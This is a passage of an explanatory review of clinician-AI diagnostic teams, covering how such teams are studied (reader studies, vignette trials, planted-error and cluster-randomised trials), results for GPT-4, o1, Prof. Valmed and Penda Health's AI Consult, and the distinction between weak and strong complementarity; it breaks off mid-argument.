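# Clinician-AI teams in diagnosis: how they are studied, what their performance depends on, and what changes when the AI's errors and reasoning are visible

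## What a clinician-AI team is

A clinician-AI team, also called a dyad, is one clinician and one AI system working on the same patient's case, with the clinician usually making the final decision. The AI may be a program that grades X-rays, an alert in the hospital's record system or a chatbot. It counts as part of a team if the clinician receives its output while still working out the diagnosis. Language models now outscore doctors on many written cases, but doctors still examine the patients and are responsible for the diagnosis, so a hospital that buys such a model will be using it alongside doctors. The accuracy of the model or the doctor alone isn't enough to work out how accurate they will be together.

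### One case and three kinds of AI

Suppose a man of 68 comes to an emergency department with a fever, a cough and some confusion. The doctor asks about his history, listens to his chest and orders blood tests and an X-ray. The AI then returns its output, which depends on what the staff chose to ask, measure and type in. The doctor weighs that output against her own impression and against things the AI never received, such as how ill the man looks. Her diagnosis, perhaps pneumonia, is the team's answer. Later evidence, such as a blood culture or a specialist panel's judgment, establishes what he had. Researchers call this the reference standard, and they can score the clinician alone, the AI alone and the team against it.

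The middle step varies considerably with the kind of AI. An image classifier takes in the X-ray and returns a probability for each condition it covers (0.7 for pneumonia, for example) or marks the suspicious area. One closely studied chest X-ray classifier was trained on about 250,000 labelled images. Image classifiers often lack the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results that a radiologist normally has, so the radiologist and the classifier work from different information.

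A risk alert runs in the background of the electronic health record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes one for sepsis, a whole-body inflammatory response that makes organs fail. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) was trained on five years of data from three hospitals. It computes a risk score from the patient's history and the measurements taken during the stay, and it alerts clinicians only once an organ shows signs of trouble. Across 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alerts and caught 82% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Of the alerts that clinicians evaluated, 38% proved to be sepsis, so the right response to most of them was to dismiss them.

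A conversational language model responds in text to whatever text the clinician types or pastes. For the man with the fever, it might list five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with the evidence for and against each and the tests to order next. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* contrasts older systems, which give only a figure such as a 78% sepsis risk and leave the physician to build the diagnostic story, with language models, which supply a fluent story of their own. The clinician can also reply, and the model's next output depends on that reply.

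### Tool or teammate

*Reimagining Healthcare Teams* (James, Singh and colleagues, 2023), a brief published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), treats AI as a member of the diagnostic team rather than a tool that people use. The brief presents its authors' views, not the agency's. It adopts five principles from an account of human healthcare teams: shared goals, clear roles, mutual trust, effective communication, and measurable processes and outcomes. Some of these fit software poorly. For example, the brief describes the AI's part in mutual trust as relying on patients to wear the device and on clinicians to order the tests, but a blood-pressure cuff relies on people in the same sense.

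A narrower criterion, which is easier to apply, is that a clinician and an AI are a team only if each one's contribution depends on the other's. An AI whose output is the same whatever the clinician thinks is a tool.

By that criterion, TREWS is mostly a tool. Its developers did draw on clinicians' past behaviour and adjusted the system after feedback, but a doctor can't discuss her reasoning about a patient with it. Yet when Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one 285-bed hospital, they spoke of a "second pair of eyes" and of a partner in their work. None of them fully understood the machine learning, and some assumed that it checked fixed thresholds, as the previous alert had. That alert fired whenever a patient met two general criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction, and it kept firing after a doctor had ruled sepsis out. The clinicians seem to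 have been won over to TREWS by better timing, fewer useless interruptions and the freedom to overrule it. Twenty interviews at a hospital where adoption was high can't show how common this attitude is elsewhere.

A chatbot that critiques the doctor's list of diagnoses comes closer to a teammate. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), built one by giving GPT-4 a long set of instructions, with no retraining. The doctor and the chatbot each analyse the case. The chatbot then returns a table showing where their lists agree and differ, with a short critique of every diagnosis, and invites discussion. Seventy US physicians worked through vignettes (written patient cases). They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used the chatbot after their own analysis, and 85% when they used it before.

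An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used the same vignettes with ordinary GPT-4 and found no significant gain. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. Everett and colleagues credit the difference between the trials' results to the collaborative design. That is plausible, but neither trial randomized doctors between the ordinary and collaborative versions, and doctors' familiarity with chatbots may have changed between the trials.

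In the transcripts, 17 of the 70 physicians typed nothing beyond the case and the answers that the procedure required. Fourteen of those 17 were in the group that gave its own opinion first, and all 14 still changed something after seeing the chatbot's analysis. So the same software was a discussion partner for some doctors and a one-off second opinion for others, which suggests that "teammate" describes how the work is arranged and how people use the model more than the model itself. Researchers also use "team" for the looser pairings.

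### The patient as a third member

James and colleagues divide diagnostic work into three dyads (patient and clinician, patient and AI, clinician and AI) and join them into a patient-clinician-AI triad. Their example in the AHRQ brief is Ms Hopkins, aged 72, whose smart watch has warned her three times in a month of an abnormal heart rhythm. She had no symptoms and doesn't trust the watch, so she told nobody until her yearly check-up. Her electrocardiogram there is normal, but her older sister has atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, and Ms Hopkins wants to know whether she needs more tests herself.

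This clinician heard about the AI's output late, from a patient who had already decided to ignore it. To use it, the clinician has to know how reliable the watch is and learn the family history from the patient. An AI can also do more or less of the work than this. IDx-DR diagnoses diabetic eye disease from images without a clinician checking the reading, while another system only moves brain scans with a suspected bleed up the radiologist's queue.

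Chatbots have since increased AI use on the patient's side of the triad. *How generative AI reconfigure clinician–AI and clinician–patient relationships* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals building models into their own systems and patient portals, while patients and clinicians also use general-purpose chatbots on their own. Biro and Salvador argue in a later AHRQ brief that the clinician's job is shifting from making the decision to reviewing the AI's, as the last check before it reaches the patient. They add that this arrangement assumes people review automated output consistently, and that people often don't.

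### From expert systems to language models

In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in *Science* that researchers should test diagnostic programs on difficult written cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers tested nearly every later system on the clinicopathological conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a long-running series of puzzling real cases with known answers. These systems included both programs that computed probabilities by Bayes' rule and expert systems, which chain together if-then rules taken from specialists. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, applied several hundred such rules to severe infections.

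These tests scored the program by itself, and mammography showed why that might not be enough. In 1998 US regulators approved the first software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check again. It came into wide use, but in 2007 Fenton and colleagues reported that American screening centres read mammograms less accurately with such software than without it. A program that finds tumours can still make a radiologist less accurate if its many false marks lead the radiologist to investigate healthy tissue.

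Language models revived the use of written cases. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, one that generates intermediate steps before answering.

### How well AI now does alone

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview on 143 of the *New England Journal* cases. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of them and ranked it first in 52%. Because some cases might have been in the training data, the researchers compared its accuracy on cases from before the training cutoff (79.8%) and after it (73.5%), and found no significant difference. On six older cases never released to the public, the model's median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians using conventional resources, though with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

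The part of the study closest to clinical practice used the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. The full o1 model and two attending physicians each listed diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which came from the model. The table shows the share of patients for whom the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

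| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and two at admission. It was compared with only two physicians, and the graders gave matching scores only 54% of the time. The *Science* version of the 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues), does not use the word "superhuman" in its title or abstract. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the task was a blinded second opinion and involved no real-time decisions. The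 case material was also all text. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that models are good at combining information a physician has already gathered but poor at much of the gathering, such as examining a patient or hearing hesitation in a voice.

OpenAI has replaced both o1 models, first with o3 and then with the GPT-5 series, and the newer results are higher. In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of its Diagnostic Orchestrator, software that runs a language model as a simulated panel of doctors. The system starts from a short abstract and must request each further finding, which a second AI program supplies from the case file. According to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304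 *New England Journal* cases, compared with 36.1% for human doctors, and 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, compared with 46.8%.

The 36.1% should be read with care because the doctors were generalists working without colleagues on cases that would normally go to specialists. Inc. Russia noted that no specialists took part. The same report shows that most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the complex cases with a short, plain prompt. The orchestrator raised the score of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, from 72% to nearly 87%, but on the emergency cases the model scored about 85% with or without the orchestrator.

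The evidence here on images is older and concerns narrower programs. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar presented a study he led of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. A classifier beat 78% of them on AUROC, the probability that a reader ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. The radiologists did not improve on average when they were given the classifier's output. The scores on written cases don't apply to images, since Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence that general-purpose models reason less well about anything other than text.

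### The case for evaluating the pair

Rodman and Laura Zwaan had by then made a broader argument in a 2026 *BMJ Quality & Safety* editorial, *We need a new paradigm to think about generative AI*. They think researchers keep testing language models under assumptions carried over from other things. One is that the model is a classifier with a fixed sensitivity, although its answers vary from run to run and with context. Another is that it should be examined like a trainee who will soon look after patients unsupervised, which is not its role. Rodman and Zwaan think both assumptions reflect a demand for infallibility that nobody makes of colleagues. Doctors ask each other for second opinions knowing that the other doctor may be wrong, and asking can still help them do better.

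From this Rodman and Zwaan conclude that studies should measure the dyad, specifically whether the clinician and the AI, with its faults left in, diagnose better together than the clinician alone. They suggest that some faults could even help. If the model relies on how common a disease is in the general population and the clinician relies on what she sees in her own clinic, the mismatch may make her reconsider the case. This is only a hypothesis, since their paper is an editorial. Their main recommendation has wider support, as *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* also calls for studies comparing physicians with AI to physicians without it.

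Their standard is lenient, though, because a pair can beat the clinician alone and still do no better than the AI alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the chatbot alone had the highest average score, 87%, although its lead over the pairs was not statistically significant. A stricter standard, strong complementarity, requires the pair to beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. How often teams fall short of it matters to the dispute over letting AI decide some cases alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Digital Health & AI, 2026) discusses that dispute.

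## How these teams are studied

A test of strong complementarity needs three scores (clinician alone, AI alone and team), but many studies report only two. Clinicians' working conditions also vary widely between studies, from a quiet room with 200 X-rays to a clinic with patients waiting, so two studies that both report team performance may have measured rather different things.

### Reading the same images twice

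Most imaging research uses the crossover reader study. Suppose ten radiologists read 200 chest X-rays. Five first read the whole set with a classifier's output on screen, and the other five read it without. After several weeks (the washout), when they should have forgotten the images, the groups swap. The researchers score both sets of readings against the reference standard and run the classifier by itself on the same images.

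Each radiologist reads the same cases with and without the AI, so differences in skill between radiologists can't be mistaken for an effect of the AI, and a fairly small panel can reveal a small gain. Half the readers start with the AI and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition. The radiologists alone, the AI alone and the two together are all scored on identical cases.

The weak point of these studies is their mix of cases. Researchers usually include a much higher proportion of diseased images than a screening clinic would see, because otherwise they would need thousands of images. If a classifier flags 90% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones, then in a study with 100 of each it raises 90 correct flags and 10 false ones, and a radiologist who trusts every flag is right nine times out of ten. When the same classifier screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have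 the disease, it raises 90 correct flags and 990 false ones, so 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. Trusting every flag could therefore serve a radiologist well in the study but would be harmful in the clinic. Radiologists in a study also know that no patient is waiting for their reading.

### Randomised trials with written cases

In a randomised vignette trial, researchers randomly choose which clinicians may use the AI and which have only ordinary resources. Both groups work through the same written cases, and the researchers compare their average scores. Nobody sees a case twice, so the trial doesn't need a washout period. But the groups may differ in ability by chance, so the trial needs more clinicians. And because no one answers the same case both with and without the AI, researchers can't tell from the averages which answers it changed. Another limitation is that someone has already gathered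 and selected the findings in each vignette.

The results depend heavily on which cases the researchers pick, as two rheumatology trials with overlapping research teams illustrate. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) gave 68 students three vignettes. Students with ChatGPT-4o and the usual resources put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students with only the usual resources. The students with ChatGPT-4o also did better than the model alone, but they took longer than the other students (505 seconds per case compared with 287).

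The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2026, had nearly the opposite result. It tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that has carried the European Union's CE mark since March 2025 and so could be sold for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three cases from published reports: Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever. About a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The control group could use anything except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah.

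| | With Prof. Valmed | Control group | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | not reported |

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in time was. The software's own score partly explains the accuracy results, since advice that is right a third of the time can't much help doctors who are right about as often without it. In the Prof. Valmed group, physicians' average confidence rose from 39% before they consulted the software to 57% afterwards, and was well above their accuracy both times. An exploratory analysis also pointed to substantial over-reliance on the software.

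ALLIANCE is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it used written cases, so its results do not establish how certified software performs in clinics. Although 82 physicians took part, they answered only three questions, each about a different disease. If the software had reliably recognised one more of these diseases, its score would have risen by 33 points. The time saving was also measured on written cases, which leave out the time a doctor spends examining a patient.

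### Recording the first answer

In a before-and-after study, the clinician diagnoses a case, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final diagnosis, all in one sitting. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* describes one such study, with 42 orthopaedic physicians and 40 cases. After their first diagnoses, the physicians saw the model's main diagnosis and five alternatives, with a warning that these might be incomplete or wrong. They then diagnosed all 40 cases again the same day and could not look anything up in between.

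What the researchers get from this is a case-by-case record of three answers, each right or wrong. Here is an invented record for 100 cases:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 9 |

The clinician alone gets 70 cases right, the AI alone also gets 70, and together they get 77. Those totals don't show that the clinician gave up eight correct diagnoses after seeing wrong advice. A second clinician who never abandons a correct diagnosis but accepts only seven of the AI's twenty good corrections would also get 77 (50 + 20 + 7). The first clinician needs to reject more bad advice and the second needs to accept more good advice, but readers can see this difference only if the paper reports case-level results.

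The design gives only weak evidence that the AI caused an improvement, because people sometimes improve simply by thinking again. Physicians in ALLIANCE also gave an answer before using any help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% in the Prof. Valmed group and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the control group. Without the control group, the first increase would have looked like a clear benefit of the tool. The study of 42 orthopaedic physicians had no control group, since all of them saw the model's suggestions. Asking for a first answer may also change how the clinician treats the AI's answer, which is why Everett and colleagues randomised the order.

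### Planting errors

Current models make so few mistakes that a trial of ordinary length may contain only a handful. In a planted-error trial, researchers therefore write the mistakes themselves. They give clinicians correct advice for some vignettes and plausible but wrong advice for others, without saying which is which, and compare the results with those of clinicians who received correct advice or none. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a hospital vignette study in which systematically biased recommendations made physicians less accurate, even when accompanied by explanations.

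Such a trial is good at measuring how much a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy. Its overall average is much less useful, because the researchers chose how often the errors appear. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 20 points on the cases that carry it, compared with no advice. If half the cases carry wrong advice, the average loss across all cases is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. If 5% do, the loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. The 10-point average would therefore be a poor forecast for a hospital whose AI errs on 5% of cases, even if its clinicians were equally susceptible to wrong advice.

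The average must also include the gain from correct advice. If *f* is the share of cases with wrong advice, *d* is the points lost on those cases and *g* is the points gained on the rest, the net change is (1 − *f*) × *g* − *f* × *d*. With a gain of 4 points and a loss of 20, the team loses 8 points on average when half the advice is wrong and gains 2.8 when 5% of it is wrong. It breaks even when one in six pieces of advice is wrong.

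This arithmetic assumes that *d* stays the same as errors become rarer, but it might not. Clinicians may check every suggestion when the AI is wrong in half of cases, but stop checking after fifty good suggestions in a row. If the loss per error doubled to 40 points at the 5% rate, the average loss would be 2 points instead of 1. Mistakes that researchers invent may also be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes.

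### Combining answers after the fact

In some studies, the clinician never sees the AI's answer. Researchers collect the clinician's and the AI's diagnoses separately and combine them by a fixed rule. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two members, so the rule has to weight the answers. It could give one point to the first diagnosis on each list, half a point to the second and a third of a point to the third. If the clinician lists pneumonia, heart failure and a lung clot, and the AI lists a lung clot, pneumonia and bronchitis, pneumonia ranks first with 1.5 points and the clot second with 1.33.

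This offline combination takes little work, and researchers can try it on answers that already exist. Li and colleagues cite studies in which mixed groups of people and language models outperformed groups of either kind. They attribute this to weakly correlated errors, meaning that the people and the models tended to fail on different cases. Combining answers offline is therefore a good way to find out how much useful information the two sets contain together. It doesn't show whether a doctor who saw the AI's list would use that information, because pride, time pressure or attachment to a particular diagnosis can affect a doctor but not the rule. Researchers also have to fix the rule beforehand or test it on new cases, because if they try twenty rules on one set of answers and report the best, some of its success will be due to luck.

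### Scoring an open-ended diagnosis

A written diagnosis can be partly right. If the 68-year-old man with the fever turns out to have pneumonia, one doctor may have written "pneumonia", another "chest infection" and a third "sepsis, source unclear". Researchers therefore write a rubric in advance for scoring such answers. It might give two points for pneumonia and one for chest infection, with further points for naming the evidence against the alternatives and choosing a sensible next test. Graders then apply the rubric without knowing which doctors had the AI's help. Preferably, two graders score each answer, and there is a set way to resolve disagreements.

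The choice of measure can change how a trial's results look. In ALLIANCE, the physicians using Prof. Valmed were slightly behind on first-ranked diagnoses but ten points ahead when any of their three diagnoses could count. Neither gap was significant, but the contrast shows why researchers should name their main measure before looking at the data.

Grading is even harder with real patients, because many go home without a confirmed diagnosis. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied patient visits to clinics in Nairobi, where a language model checked some clinicians' work. They recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing that an AI was involved. The physicians rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful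 error. They also marked specific faults, such as a main diagnosis that was probably wrong or more specific than the evidence allowed.

The graders often disagreed, even though they had training and worked examples for every score. Two physicians independently rated about a quarter of the visits. Their kappa for whether the diagnosis contained an error was 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Roughly a third of visits had a diagnostic error, so two graders guessing at that rate would agree on about 56% of visits. A kappa of 0.23 corresponds to agreement on about 66%, which isn't much better. As long as the graders are blind to group, such random disagreement tends to obscure a real difference between groups rather than create a false one.

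Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, grade the visits. On the history ratings, the models agreed with the physicians at least as well as the physicians agreed with each other. The models' grades showed 21.5% and 19.1% fewer treatment errors with the AI, compared with 12.7% fewer in the physicians' grades. Because the AI under test was also an OpenAI model, the models' grades may be biased toward the kind of note it favors, so the physicians' figure seems safer to rely on.

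### What most of the research measures

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 88 were about diagnosis. Of those 88, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, mostly in reader studies or other designs in which the same clinicians worked under both conditions. Only 36 of the 67 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31, nearly half, can show whether the AI helped the clinicians but not whether clinicians using the AI did better than the AI alone.

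About 86% of the 140 studies reported a positive result. As Strong and colleagues warn, this figure should not be treated as a success rate for clinician-AI teams, because a "positive" result could mean higher accuracy, faster reading or simply users who liked the software. Most studies measured a single task over a short period. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions, only four evaluated the AI by patient outcomes. Few studies directly examined clinicians' reliance on the AI. Trust was measured in 57 studies, mostly by asking people about it, and six checked whether trust matched how often the AI was right.

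Research on language models has grown much faster and is, if anything, further removed from patient care. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Simulated scenarios were used in 1,857 studies, exam-style tasks in 1,704 and data from real patients in 1,048. Of the studies with real data, 19 were prospective randomised trials, or about one in every 240 studies overall. At least a quarter of the 4,609 studies had samples smaller than 30. The review covers every clinical use, including writing leaflets for patients, so the number of randomised trials of clinicians diagnosing with a language model must be smaller than 19.

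Randomised trials are also rare for products on the market. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites an analysis of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, of which 22 had evidence from a randomised trial.

### Trials in live care

Researchers who test decision support in a working clinic usually randomise clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who learns something from an alert can't unlearn it for the next patient. Each clinician's patients are followed as a group, or cluster. Patients in the same cluster tend to have similar outcomes, so 9,000 patients provide less information than 9,000 independent observations would, and the analysis has to allow for this. The design can show whether patients do better when their clinicians have decision support. The large trials in mammography screening instead test an AI in place of one of two radiologists.

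The most detailed evidence on language models that advise clinicians, while leaving the decision to them, comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She said that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home, and she credited a tool called AI Consult. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

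AI Consult runs in the background of the electronic record. Each time the officer finishes a field, such as the notes or the diagnosis, the software sends what she has typed to GPT-4o, which returns a colour with a reason and a suggested action. Green requires no action, yellow gives advice she can choose to read, and red opens a window she must acknowledge, though she can still keep her original decision. Officers had to click a button to run an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

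From January to April 2025, Penda switched the tool on for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, it logged alerts without showing them. Across nearly 40,000 visits, this gave Korom and colleagues a case-level record similar to that of a before-and-after study, with the first alert reflecting the clinician's own work and the last reflecting the clinician's response. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended on a red alert, which suggests that clinicians with the tool were often not seeing its warnings or not acting on them. Penda made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed them how they ranked against each other. The share of visits ending on red then fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. The share beginning with a red alert also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%, so the clinicians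 seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them.

In the main period, after the first month, the blinded physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group (in roughly 29% of visits instead of 35%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. During the first month, the reduction in diagnostic errors was only 6%, which could easily have been chance. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

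Only officers with AI Consult received the coaching and the rankings, so the 16% reflects the combined effect of the software and the management campaign. An officer who knows that her boss is counting her red alerts may write more careful notes whatever the AI tells her. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the graders.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a separate trial of the software in the same network. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged, and this time there were no added incentives to use the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician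 decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Patients were spread unevenly across the clinics, which may explain why the adjustment reversed the direction of the effect. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker people, the raw percentages compare different mixes of patients. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, though an effect that changes sign with the adjustment deserves some caution.

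The written record did improve. In the 2,000 visits that reviewers assessed, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult, with a similar gain for treatment plans. Several explanations could reconcile this with the main result. Many infections clear up regardless of the recorded diagnosis, so a better one may not change the outcome within two weeks. Some of the gain may reflect better notes rather than better care. The trial was also small for the question, since cutting a 2% failure rate by a quarter would spare about 23 patients in a group of 4,700, a difference that chance alone could produce. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

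Officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red-alert messages and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4%. A trial with Penda's earlier coaching might have produced a larger effect, or it might only have improved the records.

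Some features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Officers with and without the tool worked side by side and could swap ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to it. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some control officers may already have picked up habits from AI Consult. Penda audits its clinicians regularly, which may leave less room for improvement than at a clinic that doesn't. Reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the software, but a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

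Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o. Penda preferred it to slower reasoning models because an alert is of little use once the patient has left for the pharmacy. Newer models might give better advice. Neither study has a score for the AI alone, because the software only commented on an officer's notes.

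## When the team does better than either member

### Weak and strong complementarity

Let *H* be the accuracy of the clinician alone, *A* the accuracy of the AI alone and *T* the accuracy of the team, all on the same cases. The team shows weak complementarity if *T* > *H* and strong complementarity if *T* > max(*H*, *A*), meaning it beats the better member. If the clinician gets 74 cases in 100 right, the AI 86 and the team 80, the team has weak complementarity but not strong.

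The two standards differ only when the AI is the better member. If the clinician is better, a team that beats her has also beaten the AI. With a language model that outscores doctors on written cases, the choice of standard can therefore decide whether a trial counts as a success. A doctor who copied every answer from such a model would have *T* = *A* and meet the weak standard without contributing anything.

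### Two trials of GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 physicians through three US medical centres in late 2023 and gave half of them GPT-4 through the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders used a rubric that scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The researchers also ran GPT-4 by itself three times on each case.

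The same group then tested management reasoning, which is the choice of tests and treatments when several answers may be defensible. If a scan happens to show a lung nodule, an immediate biopsy may suit a patient who is unlikely to come back, while periodic scans may suit one with a short life expectancy. In the trial, published in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians worked through up to five cases that gave them information in stages, and half of them had GPT-4. The scores look low because the rubrics listed everything that an expert panel thought reasonable. The preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), warns against reading 40% as a failing mark.

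| | Diagnostic trial | Management trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 35.7% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 as well | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Gain from GPT-4, in points (95% confidence interval) | 2 (−4 to 8) | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |

The diagnostic scores are medians and the management scores are means. The gains come from statistical models that allow for differences between doctors and cases, so they don't exactly equal the gaps between the scores.

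The diagnostic trial did not establish even weak complementarity. Its confidence interval includes gains of up to 8 points, so *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as a null finding rather than proof that GPT-4 makes no difference. The teams seem much further from strong complementarity, since GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who were using it.

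However, GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts and entered along with each case and its questions. The doctors had no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model once at most. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a difference in prompting skill. Goh and colleagues offer this explanation, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test it. The trial also did not test whether doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

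The management trial did show weak complementarity. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher overall than doctors without it, and 12.1 points higher on the diagnostic questions within the cases. They scored an estimated 0.9 points lower than GPT-4 alone, with an interval from 9.0 points lower to 7.2 points higher. The researchers had only 25 answers from the model alone, so the trial can't rule out that doctors with GPT-4 did modestly better than the model, which would be strong complementarity, or that they fell fairly far short of it.

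Part of the gain may also come from longer answers. Graders did not deduct points for wrong statements, and longer answers tended to score higher. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain fell from 6.5 points to 3.7. Doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. Graders saw a risk of severe harm in 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it.

On these averages, doctors using GPT-4 in the diagnostic trial gained about a ninth of the advantage that GPT-4 alone had over unaided doctors (2 points out of 18), while those in the management trial gained about nine-tenths (7.3 out of 8.0). Both trials used GPT-4, recruited through the same three centres and overlapped in time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, lists the task, the available information, the scoring and the interaction style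 as possible reasons for the difference. The management trial also gave its doctors basic instruction in using GPT-4, but this seems too little to explain so large a difference.

Strong complementarity sometimes occurs. In the rheumatology trial with 68 medical students, those with ChatGPT-4o outscored both the unaided students and the model, although on only three cases.

### Why a pair might beat both members

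Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, give the usual reason for expecting a pair to do well. People contribute an understanding of context and ethical judgment, while AI contributes speed and an ability to find patterns in large amounts of data. Applied to diagnosis, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each member knows something that the other doesn't, so each is right on some cases that the other gets wrong.
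2. On a given case, the clinician can tell whose answer is better.
3. Therefore the pair gets more cases right than either member would alone.

The argument is valid if the clinician can always tell which answer is right. She can't, so we need to know how often she has to choose correctly for the team to do better than either member. Suppose that in 100 cases the clinician and the AI are both right on 66 and both wrong on 6, only the AI is right on 20, and only the clinician is right on 8. Working alone, the clinician would score 74 and the AI would score 86. If the clinician sees both answers and picks one, her choice can affect the result only in the 28 cases where exactly one of them is right.

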